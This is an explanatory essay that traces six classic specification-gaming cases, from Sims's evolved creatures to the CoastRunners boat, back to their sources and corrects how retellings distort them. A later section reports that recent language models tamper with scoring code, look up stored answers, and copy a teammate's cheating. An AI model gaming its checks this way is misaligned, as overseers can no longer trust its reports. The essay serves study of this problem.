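# Six standard examples of specification gaming and their original sources

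## What specification gaming is and how six cases became its standard examples

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective given to a system without achieving what its designers wanted. In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student who gets a better mark by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing. Later papers still cite the post for the term. Many researchers call the same behaviour reward hacking.

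Writers explaining specification gaming have for years relied on a small stock of cases, and six appear repeatedly: the virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved, an evolved circuit that turned out to be a radio, Tom Murphy's paused game of Tetris, a boat going in circles in the game CoastRunners, a flipped Lego brick, and a robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. The experiments date from 1994 to 2017, and none involves a language model.

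### The vocabulary, in a greenhouse

An invented example introduces most of the terms. A company wants a robot to keep its greenhouse tomatoes watered. Nobody can write "well-watered tomatoes" as a formula, so the engineers put a moisture probe in every pot and score the robot by the readings. The reading is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome they want. The objective, which is whatever a system is set to maximise, is the day's total of all readings. The probes sit just under the surface of the soil, so a light splash every few minutes keeps the readings high but leaves the roots dry. A robot that settles into this routine is gaming its specification.

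Reinforcement learning is one way to train such a robot by trial and error. The robot moves, at first more or less at random, and receives a number called the reward. The training procedure then makes the moves that led to high total reward more likely. It does this by changing the policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns a camera image into the robot's next movement.

An untrained robot may never get a full can to a pot, leaving it with no reward to learn from. Engineers therefore often add a shaping reward, which is extra reward for an intermediate step. Suppose they give the robot one point each time it fills its can. A round trip to the plants takes a minute and earns six points, five from the probes and one for the refill. Emptying the can down the drain and refilling it takes five seconds, which earns twelve points a minute. Under this objective, the best policy is to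 stay at the tap and keep emptying and refilling the can.

This problem has a known mathematical solution. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping rewards can change which policy is best if they are not "potential-based". A potential-based reward starts from a number Φ(*s*) that roughly measures how promising each state *s* is. Moving from *s* to a new state *s′* then earns γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where γ is a factor just below one that makes later rewards count for less. If Φ is the amount of water in the can, the robot gains reward when it fills the can and loses reward when it empties it, so the loop at the tap earns nothing. The robot also loses reward when it waters a tomato, but over a long run the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ of the starting state whatever it does, so the ranking of policies does not change.

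Engineers using an evolutionary algorithm instead generate, say, 300 random designs, score each one with a formula called the fitness function, keep the best, and vary and recombine those to make the next generation. If the fitness function is again the total of the probe readings, a few hundred generations may well end in the same light splash, because nothing in the procedure takes the tomatoes into account.

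### Where the gap can lie

In both greenhouse failures, the objective itself is at fault. The engineers wrote a formula that could be maximized easily without doing what they wanted, and the search found that shortcut. Better search makes this problem worse because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss. The weaker one could then end up closer to what the designers intended.

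The gap can also lie in the simulator or the physical surroundings. The formula may be sound, but the world in which the system acts differs from the one its designers pictured. The DeepMind post gives the example of a simulated robot, from a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet, that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulated physics allowed. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the same problem can arise in the real world, where there are no simulator bugs, because it comes from a false assumption about the surroundings, often one the designer never considered. A system that optimises city traffic, for instance, might run on routing infrastructure with security holes that nobody had thought to rule out.

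The remaining place is the human judgement used as feedback. Designers who distrust their own formulas can ask people to watch clips of the robot and say which they prefer. They then use those judgements to train a network, called a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer and supplies the reward. This helps because a well-watered plant is often easier to recognise than to define. But the evaluators see only what the camera shows, so a robot that empties its can behind the foliage may appear to be watering the plant. The reward model can also make its own errors on behaviour unlike its training data, though further feedback can correct some of them.

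Two related problems fall outside these three. In reward tampering, a system changes the objective where it is stored, for example by overwriting the reward on the computer that holds it, or by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the system still learns an undesired goal, which becomes apparent when circumstances change. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a subtler mechanism.

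The definition is also hard to apply, particularly to old cases, because a surprising solution is sometimes exactly what the designers hoped for. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, astonished professional players with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, and nobody calls that gaming. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped brick on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. They add that a loophole is a good sign for someone who is only testing a learning algorithm, because it shows that the algorithm can maximise what it is given. Whether a behaviour counts as specification gaming therefore depends on what the experimenters wanted, and the best evidence for that is usually their own account.

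### How the canon formed

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, published a list of specification gaming examples in April 2018. It began with 30 entries, most of which other people had already found and summarised. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had collected some on a web page about the much-told anecdote of a neural network that learns to spot tanks. Joel Lehman and colleagues had gathered stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, Alex Irpan had written about the failings of reinforcement learning, and Catherine Olsson had contributed examples too. Krakovna merged this material into one spreadsheet with a common format and added a form for anyone to submit a case.

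She also required each entry to be a clear hack, meaning behaviour that literally met the stated objective while defeating its purpose. Solutions that were merely poor or merely surprising did not qualify. Krakovna acknowledged that the category was somewhat vague, and she decided the doubtful cases herself.

The list caught on more than Krakovna had expected. Submissions through the form soon added another 20 entries, and the DeepMind post of April 2020 put the total at around 60. Longterm Wiki's catalogue entry for the list, *specification gaming examples database*, describes it as a curated, crowd-sourced collection and a go-to reference on the subject. She estimated that the early work of building and maintaining the list took about ten hours.

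She attributes the list's success partly to the examples being fun to read. She also found them useful in arguments. People who hear a single case tend to answer that the designers could simply close that loophole. That answer is much harder to defend after fifty cases, because each loophole looks obvious only afterwards. One reader valued the list because it gave them real examples with a source to use in conversation, where before they had to make one up on the spot.

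The collection is good evidence that specification gaming happens and takes many forms, but it can't show how often it happens. People sent in cases because they were striking, and nobody counted the experiments that produced ordinary results.

The 2020 DeepMind post illustrated a handful of entries with animated clips and arranged them by cause. They include three of the six standard cases: the Lego brick, the boat and the grasping hand. The post itself became a source. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the boat and the hand one sentence each and cites the DeepMind post for both, although that post names the original source under each clip. The post does not discuss Sims's creatures, the radio or the Tetris game, which reached readers through the lists and older retellings.

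### What one line keeps and what it drops

A list entry gives what the designers wanted, what happened instead, and the source. That is enough for a reader who wants to know whether such things occur. But the entry tends to omit the numbers and qualifications, and it may not record whether the behaviour appeared in every run or only one, whether the experimenters were looking for it, or how long the loophole stayed open after they noticed it.

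The wording also changes slightly with each retelling. The boat hits green blocks in the DeepMind post, but it collects powerups in Rogero's sentence. Krakovna worked largely from summaries in the earlier lists and shortened or clarified some of them, so an entry could already be a summary of a summary when her list was published.

A larger change appears in the comments under *specification gaming examples in ai*, a second forum posting of the list. One reader singled out an agent that acted inside a virtual version of a shooting game, generated by a learned model. In the passage the reader quoted, the agent moved so that the monsters never shot a single fireball "in some rollouts", meaning in some of the runs. The reader described the agent as literally "hacking the Matrix to gain superpowers". The joke is good and not really false, but someone who read only the joke would not learn that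 the trick worked only in some runs.

### Why the six cases are now history

Recent studies of language models show that specification gaming exists without relying on older examples such as the boat and the Lego brick. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, documents models that tampered with the code meant to score them or looked up a stored answer instead of computing it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found at least some gaming by every model tested in most of its settings, including settings that involved no programming, and more gaming after reinforcement learning had trained a model to reason. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) found that gaming can also spread between agents, since those that rarely cheated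 alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Rates vary widely. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, some of the newest models hardly ever cheat on ordinary tasks, while others do so quite often. Whether more capable models game more is unsettled, and Rogero reports studies that point in both directions. METR observes that recent models differ from the older cases in their knowledge. The agent in the boat game had no general knowledge of how people meant the game to work, so it could not have known that it was gaming anything. Recent models can often identify a behaviour as unwanted, and sometimes do it anyway.

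The older cases keep their value as explanations, provided that they happened as people tell them. Four questions help to check this.

- What did the experimenters optimise? The exact formula matters, and so does its origin, since a score that came ready-made with a game is a different kind of mistake from one that an engineer wrote for the purpose.
- What did the system do, in how many runs, and was this the final result or a stage on the way to it?
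- What did the authors do next? Some loopholes close with one extra term in a formula. An author may also have left one open on purpose, because the failure was the point of the demonstration.
- What do the retellings change? A dropped "sometimes" is a small matter if the mechanism is right, and a serious one if the story serves as evidence of how often such things happen.

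## Karl Sims's creatures and the evolved radio

The two oldest of the six cases come from evolutionary algorithms, one applied to simulated bodies and the other to real transistors. Both experiments largely succeeded, and the behaviour that later made them famous takes up only a small part of the original papers.

Karl Sims, who worked on computer graphics at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, published his results in 1994 as a four-minute video and two papers. One paper, for the SIGGRAPH graphics conference, covers creatures that evolved to swim, walk, jump and follow a light. The other, for the Artificial Life IV conference, covers creatures that competed in pairs for a cube. His web page for the video, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), also points to a reel of bloopers with "unexpected methods of cheating".

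### How body and controller evolved together

A Sims creature is a set of rigid blocks connected by joints. Its genes form a graph of nodes and arrows. Each node describes one kind of block, including its size and the type of joint that attaches it, and the arrows specify which block attaches to which. Two arrows to the same leg node produce two similar legs. An arrow from a node back to itself produces a chain of blocks, such as a tail.

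Each node contains a smaller graph that describes the control circuit for that block. Sensors measure joint angles, contact or the direction of a light. Simple processing units, which Sims calls neurons, add, compare or multiply these signals or generate their own rhythmic ones, and their outputs control the forces at the joints. When the program copies a leg, it also copies the circuit that moves it. Body and controller therefore evolve together, and a creature survives only if the two work well as a pair.

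A typical population had 300 creatures. The program tested each one for perhaps ten simulated seconds, kept the best fifth, and filled the remaining 240 places with their offspring. The fittest parents had the most offspring. Some offspring were mutated copies of one parent, and others combined pieces of two parents' graphs. Sims ran many separate evolutions of 50 to 100 generations. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a 32-processor supercomputer.

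To simulate water, Sims turned gravity off and added drag. The fitness function for swimming measured the speed of the creature's centre of mass. It used the greatest distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles scored low, and gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so that one push at the start was not enough. For walking, he restored gravity, added a floor with friction, and again scored speed, ignoring vertical movement.

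### Falling over, twitching and paddles

On land, a tall creature can score well by falling over, without walking or even having a working joint. If a thin, rigid tower ten metres high topples without slipping, its centre of mass ends up five metres to one side, which is an average of half a metre per second over a ten-second test. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much.

In two sentences of the SIGGRAPH paper, Sims warns that creatures may reach high speeds by simply falling over and describes a settling phase that prevents it. Before the test begins, the simulation runs without friction or joint forces until the creature's centre of mass stops sinking. A tower is therefore already lying on the ground when scoring starts.

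The story of creatures that fell over comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers in the field. It reports that in Sims's first attempts at locomotion the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and that some somersaulted to keep moving forward. Sims's original account, published 24 years earlier, doesn't describe any creature that fell over, but he is a co-author of the 2018 paper, so this is late first-hand testimony.

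In both 1994 papers, Sims warns that evolving creatures will inevitably exploit any simulator error that leaks energy, even a rounding error. He calls this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator. He does not name a particular bug, but Lehman and colleagues describe two.

In the first case, some of Sims's swimmers moved through the water at high speed by rapidly twitching small body parts, using energy created by errors in the simulation. The simulator originally used Euler's method, which moves each body part forward in small time steps and treats its velocity as constant within a step. This works well for slow movements, but errors accumulate when a part reverses direction quickly. In the textbook example of a weight bouncing on a spring, each step of length Δ*t* multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔ*t*)², where ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. With steps of a hundredth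 of a second, each step adds about 0.4% to the energy at one bounce per second and about 39% at ten. The SIGGRAPH paper describes a more accurate method that adjusts its own step size, which is consistent with the account that Sims had replaced the original method by then.

The other bug affected jumpers. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air.

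In a better-known version of the self-hitting story, the creatures have paddles. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in *The Power of Simulation*, writes that some creatures exploited a bug in the way the simulator conserved momentum by growing paddle-like appendages and hitting themselves with them to move. Neither of the 1994 papers contains this story. Hayles gives no source for it, but she follows it directly with Sims's general warning about energy leaks, which a reader could easily take as evidence for the paddles. She had watched Sims's videotape and discussed it at length with a colleague, so the story may come from either. The story may also describe the same collision bug that the jumpers exploited. Until an earlier source turns up, the paddles should be credited to her essay.

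Later attempts to evolve such creatures are stronger evidence of the general pattern than any single anecdote. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe rebuilding Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000. When they scored swimmers by distance alone, they tended to get creatures that pushed off once and drifted to a halt. Giving extra weight to speed late in the test, as Sims had done, helped, but many populations still got stuck at this stage. Other creatures started the test folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass. Taylor and Massey thought a careful enough fitness function could presumably rule out every such trick. However, they had wanted to specify only the general behaviour and leave the details to evolution, and long lists of exclusions defeated that purpose.

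Peter Krcah had similar trouble when he evolved creatures to jump, as Lehman and colleagues also recount. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and occasionally got a tall tower that stood still. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. It kicked its foot off the floor and toppled head first, swinging the foot high into the air, and scored nearly ten times better than earlier jumpers. Sims had scored the height of a creature's lowest part. If that means the lowest part at each moment, neither of these tricks would have worked, because the whole creature has to leave the ground.

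### Is falling on the cube a fair win?

In the competition paper, two creatures start on opposite sides of a cube and have eight simulated seconds to gain control of it. The program measures the final distance from the cube's centre to the nearest point of each body. With distances *d*₁ and *d*₂, the first creature's fitness is

*f*₁ = 1 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

and its opponent's fitness is 2 − *f*₁. A creature that finishes one unit away while its opponent is three units away scores 1.5 to 0.5. If both touch the cube, the one that surrounds it more wins.

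A tall creature could win this contest by toppling onto the cube, a strategy Sims calls inelegant. To discourage it, he let each body settle under gravity before the contest and placed each creature behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so that taller creatures had to start further back. Hayles says that Sims had actually seen a creature topple onto the cube, though he does not say so himself. She adds that he corrected for height with a formula and limited how tall creatures could get. The paper mentions no such formula or limit, only the sloping plane.

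Toppling is easier to defend in the contest than in the walking test. Sims wanted the walking test to produce a creature that could keep moving, and a tower can only fall once. One fall is enough in the contest, because a creature lying on the cube does control it.

Sims's results suggest that he did not regard falling onto the cube as cheating. Even with the sloping plane in place, some creatures reached out while falling forward and landed on top of the cube, and Sims lists this among the successful methods without complaint. The best argument for calling it specification gaming is that he also hoped competition would lead to more complex and interesting behaviour, which a falling tower does not provide. Still, toppling onto the cube looks more like a fair win in a style he disliked. It would probably not meet Krakovna's requirement of a clear hack, whereas falling over in the walking test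 easily would.

### An oscillator made of ten transistors

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment that Paul Layzell ran with evolved circuits. Earlier work relied on FPGAs, commercial chips whose internal connections a computer can rearrange. In *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (1998), Layzell complains that researchers could not choose the components inside these chips and could attach test equipment to only a small part of them, so he built his own board.

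The board is a triangular grid of electronic switches, with plug-in cards that hold the components. A computer can connect the components in any combination by opening and closing switches, and it can set up a new circuit in less than a thousandth of a second. The evolutionary algorithm could therefore test every candidate as a physical circuit, without a simulator. The switches have some resistance and a little capacitance and inductance, so they can affect how a circuit behaves.

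Layzell plugged in ten transistors and set the algorithm to produce a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady repeating signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted to do without them. He had reason to think this was possible because Adrian Thompson, another Sussex researcher, had evolved a circuit that apparently used stray electrical properties of its chip for timing.

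A network of transistors oscillates only under precise electrical conditions, which random wiring almost never produces. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of actual oscillation, evolution had nothing to build on at first, so he also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was just noise. This extra reward had the same purpose as the points for filling the watering can in the greenhouse example, and it created a similar loophole.

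The fitness function was:

- *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|), if *f* is above 60 Hz
- *a*, if *f* is 60 Hz or below

Here *a* is the amplitude and *f* is the frequency, both averaged over 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies are *f*min and *f*max, so their ratio rewards a steady frequency. The last bracket is largest when *f* equals the 25 kHz target. The constant *k* is 0.00012 volts per hertz, which converts 25 kHz to 3 volts.

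Suppose a circuit produces a steady 25 kHz signal with an amplitude of 0.1 volts. With amplitude measured in volts, its fitness is 0.1 + 0.00012 × 1 × 25,000, or 3.1. Another circuit has the same amplitude, but its frequency varies between 16 and 24 kHz and averages 20 kHz. Its steadiness ratio is two thirds and the bracketed term is 20,000, so its fitness is 0.1 + 0.00012 × 2/3 × 20,000, or 1.7. The steady circuit, which is the one Layzell wanted, scores clearly higher.

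However, the score does not depend on where the signal comes from. Twenty samples take only two milliseconds. If a circuit picked up an outside 25 kHz signal that stayed steady for that long, and amplified it to 0.03 volts, it would score 3.03, almost as much as the real oscillator. The measuring equipment registered a frequency only when the signal exceeded 10 millivolts. The reward for amplitude could thus favour circuits that amplified whatever they received, and once the output passed 10 millivolts, those circuits could start to earn the much larger reward for frequency.

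Layzell set the 60 Hz limit so that no circuit could earn frequency points by picking up the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity. The limit did not rule out signals from nearby computers.

### Ten oscillators and some apparent radios

Ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators that came within 1% of the target frequency and had an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell describe them as the first oscillators evolved in hardware to reach their target, but could not fully explain how the circuits worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included the expected stray capacitance did not oscillate.

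Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell write that "it seems" these circuits had amplified radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, which were stable enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board, connected to an open switch, served as the aerial. Bird and Layzell don't report how many circuits did this or in how many runs.

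The evidence for this explanation is good but incomplete. Picking up radio waves this way requires a very high input impedance, which means the circuit draws almost no current from the signal. Many of the non-oscillating circuits passed a simple test for this. Their output voltage rose when someone held a hand near the board and fell again if the person was earthed, which shows that they were sensitive enough to act as receivers. Switching off the PCs would have tested the rest of the explanation more directly, but Bird and Layzell report no such trial. They also drop their hedge in the abstract, where they state that the transistors sensed and used radio waves from nearby PCs.

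Other circuits also depended on equipment in the laboratory. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope examining them was connected, because current flowed to ground through it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, but worked again after the computer reconfigured them.

The radio circuits are a clear case of specification gaming because the fitness function rewarded them even though they failed at what the experiment was meant to achieve, but the paper treats them as its main result. Bird and Layzell were interested in how evolution produces new senses, as when bones from the jaws of early vertebrates became parts of the mammalian ear. They argue that a simulation cannot reproduce this, because its programmer must decide in advance which features of the world can affect the creature. Layzell's circuits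 acquired a radio sensor that nobody had given them. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier comparable device, an "ear" that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. It consisted of metal threads growing in a chemical solution, and Pask trained it in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

### What happened to the radio in the retelling

The successful oscillators are the detail most easily left out of retellings. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that a few circuits worked as intended, but it reduces the radios to "one circuit" and omits the qualifier "it seems". It also presents the experiment as a joint effort by Bird and Layzell, although their paper credits the oscillator work to Layzell. The article is still valuable for its interviews. Layzell said he had reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor", as one might to a child who solves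 a common problem in an original way.

Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) correctly explains that the reward for amplitude led to circuits that amplified noise. But it leaves out the ten successful runs and says that the algorithm "in the end" produced radios, as if the whole experiment had ended there. It also wrongly attributes the work to a team from Duke University, probably because Duke's website hosts a copy of the paper. Neither article mentions the idea of a new kind of sensor, which was the reason Bird and Layzell wrote the paper.

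Retellings also change smaller details. ScienceBlog's *Sine o’ the times*, an early summary of a *New Scientist* report, places the aerial on a nearby circuit board, but it was part of the board that held the transistors. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* says that the software "built a radio" instead of an oscillator, but half of the runs did build an oscillator.

People also confuse the radio with Thompson's chip, since both circuits came from Sussex and both exploited physical effects that engineers normally try to exclude. One forum commenter who had mentioned an evolved radio looked for a source, found a description of the chip, and concluded that the device had not been a radio after all. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) presents the chip as the first circuit evolved directly on an FPGA. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz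 signal from a 10 kHz one. According to Lehman and colleagues, it did so perfectly after 5,000 generations, but only on that particular chip and at the temperature of the laboratory. When Thompson disabled parts that seemed to be disconnected from the main circuit, it performed worse. The chip is not an example of specification gaming, because it did what Thompson had asked.

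## The paused Tetris game and the looping boat

Sims and Layzell wrote their fitness functions themselves. In the two video game cases, by contrast, Tom Murphy's program derived its objective from a recording of a person playing, and researchers at the AI company OpenAI used the built-in score of a boat racing game.

Murphy, a programmer with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, presented his system on 1 April 2013 at SIGBOVIK, a joke conference for computer scientists. His paper, *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013), is also full of jokes, but he states in a disclaimer near the top that the work is "100% real". The system uses two programs to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console. Murphy explains in *Learnfun and Playfun*, the summary of a conference talk, that the first program deduces what "winning"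 is from a person's play, and the second searches for the button presses that "win" the most.

### How the program measured progress

The console has only 2,048 bytes of general memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Games store important facts, such as the score or the player's position, at fixed places in it. Murphy played each game briefly and recorded his button presses. He then replayed them in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, and copied the memory's contents 60 times a second. The first program, learnfun, uses only this data, not the picture or sound. It looks for bytes that rise as Murphy plays, on the assumption that winning always means some value going up.

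One byte is often not enough to measure progress. In Super Mario Bros., one byte holds the world and another the level within that world. When Mario moves from level 1-4 to level 2-1, the level byte falls from 4 to 1 even though he has advanced. Learnfun therefore compares bytes lexicographically, using the second byte only to break ties in the first. The pair (2, 1) ranks above (1, 4) because 2 is greater than 1. For two bytes, this is equivalent to comparing 256 × world + level, which here rises from 260 to 513.

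Learnfun has no built-in information about which bytes hold the world and the level. It starts with an empty ordered list and adds randomly chosen bytes one at a time. A byte qualifies if, whenever all the bytes already on the list stay the same from one frame to the next, it never decreases, and it increases at least once. The list is complete when no remaining byte qualifies.

This rule is too strict for some useful bytes. Mario's horizontal position, for example, generally rises but falls whenever he steps back from an obstacle. Murphy therefore built many orderings from different slices of the recording, such as each tenth of it or every hundredth frame. He weighted each ordering by how far it rose between the start and end of the whole recording, and gave no weight to those that fell. Roughly, a stretch of play scores well if the orderings that rise during it outweigh those that fall.

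Murphy wanted this objective to be simple and general, and it has obvious blind spots. In the fighting game The Karate Kid, the main aim is to reduce the opponent's health, which the objective cannot reward because the byte that stores it goes down.

### How the program chose its moves

The second program, playfun, also depends on the recording. It cuts Murphy's button presses into chunks of ten frames, or a sixth of a second, and builds its play from them, favouring those he used most. The chunks included the start button because Murphy had pressed it to get through the Tetris menus, but during a game that button pauses play.

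Playfun keeps 40 candidate futures, each a planned sequence of button presses lasting between 50 and 800 frames. It then repeats these steps:

1. Save the complete state of the emulator.
2. Take the first ten frames of each future as a possible next move.
3. For each possible move, restore the saved state, play the ten frames, and try all 40 futures from that point. This makes about 1,600 combinations for a sixth of a second of play.
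4. Commit to the move with the best prospects, counting only the futures in which the objective rises.
5. Replace the worst futures with random ones or altered copies of the best one, and extend any that have become too short.

Counting only the good futures makes sense because the emulator is deterministic. If a sequence of presses works once from a given state, it will work again, so playfun can follow it. But the search was slow, taking about an hour on a fast desktop computer to produce sixteen seconds of play.

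Murphy developed the system on Super Mario Bros., where it cleared the first level every time. He then ran it on other games with the same settings and reported what happened on the first attempt.

### What happened in Tetris

Playfun spent several seconds going in and out of the Tetris menu before it began a game, and it never completed a line. Murphy describes its placement of the pieces as "worse than random" and suggests that this may be because the game awards a few points for each piece placed. If so, the objective favoured dropping pieces quickly over fitting them together.

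As the screen filled up, playfun's moves briefly looked a little more like Tetris, probably because some of the futures it simulated now reached the end of the game. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, playfun paused it and left it paused. Murphy writes, "Truly, the only winning move is not to play," borrowing a line from the 1983 film *WarGames*.

Murphy explains the pause more fully for Bubble Bobble, a game in which a small dinosaur traps monsters in bubbles. On the dinosaur's last life, playfun paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds of game time, while it went through one set of futures after another until a good one came up by chance. It then resumed play and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy thinks the paused game probably looked like modest progress because some bytes continue to rise during a pause, including one that tracks the position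 in the music. He had seen a similar effect during development, when all the futures sometimes ended up with no button presses.

Murphy does not say why playfun resumed Bubble Bobble but not Tetris. In *Wireheading :)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested that each step of the pause gave the program another chance to find good moves, and that it found some in Bubble Bobble but was trapped in Tetris.

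Some invented numbers show how the explanation fits the method. Suppose an ordering based on the music has a weight of 0.1, one based on the score has a weight of 0.6, and the score resets when the game ends. If playfun continues, the music ordering rises and the score ordering falls, for a total of −0.5. If it pauses, only the music ordering rises, for a total of +0.1. In Tetris, new futures make no difference once no sequence of buttons can make room for the next piece. In Bubble Bobble, a new future may contain an escape worth more than 0.1.

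Another commenter thought the program would still have paused even if it had searched far enough ahead to complete lines. That is plausible for a game that is already lost, but a program that could complete lines would presumably reach that position less often.

Murphy left the loophole open. He lists the "start button problem" among the things to fix, since playfun often pressed the button in annoying ways, but he was reluctant to ban it. He considered letting playfun skip a turn instead, which would preserve the useful part of pausing in Bubble Bobble.

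The pause counts as specification gaming because the program can satisfy the objective by freezing the screen, without playing Tetris. The bad stacking may be the more instructive failure if Murphy's guess about the points is right, because the objective would then have been causing bad play long before the pause. The pause only delayed a loss that was one piece away.

### Was the program trying not to lose?

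Retellings usually give the program a motive. Popular Science's 2018 article *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* says it was "determined not to lose at Tetris". *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's list, says it pauses indefinitely "to avoid losing".

This is reasonable shorthand for the outcome, but Murphy never told the program not to lose. Losing mattered only through its effect on the bytes in the orderings. In other games that effect was small, and the program lost lives in ways that a program with a general aim of not losing would have avoided. At the start of level 1-3 in Super Mario Bros., Mario jumped straight into a pit. Murphy believes this was the best available future by the program's measure, since lives were not part of the objective and Mario went back only one screen. According to another entry in the list, the program "deliberately dies" in Bubble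 Bobble to teleport. In Murphy's account, losing a life looked like a fast way to reach the corner where the dinosaur reappears.

The program needed a recording of someone playing, so Popular Science is also wrong to say that it "could teach itself to play". Murphy names learning without a recording as a possible next step. For similar reasons, it is misleading to say that the program learned to pause. The pause button press came from Murphy's recording, and the search selected it within a single game. Playfun does give more weight to chunks that seem to work, but it has no policy that improves over many games of Tetris.

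In the 2013 paper, the *WarGames* line comes directly after the description of the pause, though people sometimes take it for a later embellishment. Popular Science correctly quotes it from the paper.

### The boat in the lagoon

The boat is a more conventional case of reinforcement learning. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, so it used the score as the reward and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

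The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players and, according to OpenAI, higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

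Whether circling beats finishing depends on how quickly each earns points and how long the boat can keep going. As an invented example, suppose the course has 60 targets worth 100 points each and takes 120 seconds to complete. A boat that hits them all scores 6,000 points, or 50 per second. A circle in the lagoon takes five seconds and earns 300 points, or 60 per second, so a boat that circles for 120 seconds scores 7,200. If it could keep circling for ten minutes, it would reach 36,000, while a boat that had finished the race would still have 6,000.

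A bonus for finishing could fix the problem, but it would have to be large, because it arrives at the very end and reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. Without discounting, if every attempt ended after 120 seconds, a bonus of more than 1,200 points would make finishing the better choice. If each second of delay reduced the value of a reward by 1 percent, the bonus would have to exceed about 2,340 points. With a ten-minute limit, it would have to be far larger.

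OpenAI's post does not give the raw scores, the learning algorithm, the number of human players, the length of an attempt or the number of training runs that ended in the lagoon. It also leaves out what the human players were trying to do. If they were racing, as most people would, they may have passed up easy points, and the 20 percent would not show that the agent was better at scoring. The agent clearly earned a high score without finishing, so these gaps matter little for the main point, but they make the 20 percent a poor basis for any wider comparison between the agent and people.

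### Whose reward was it?

The best-known retelling changes the origin of the reward. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting green blocks, and present the boat as an example of poorly designed reward shaping. The points do resemble a shaping reward, but they were the game's own score, not something OpenAI's researchers added to help the agent learn. The score apparently made up the whole reward.

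The difference affects the remedy. Engineers can remove a bad shaping reward, or make it potential-based, and still have the reward for the real task. If they had removed the boat's points for targets, it would have had nothing to learn from. OpenAI's mistake was to use the game's existing score as a proxy for winning the race. That mistake is easier to make than designing a bad bonus, because the score already exists.

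*AI Finds A Way* (2026) correctly explains that using the in-game score as the reward was standard practice for games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games for testing learning algorithms. But it wrongly counts CoastRunners among them. Broadview Press' *Case Study*, a teaching handout, also calls it "an Atari boat racing game", though it describes the score correctly. OpenAI's agent played the game through Universe, the company's software for training and testing agents, and the screenshot in the post shows a web game. Rogero writes "powerups" where the original account has "targets", but none of these errors affects the mechanism.

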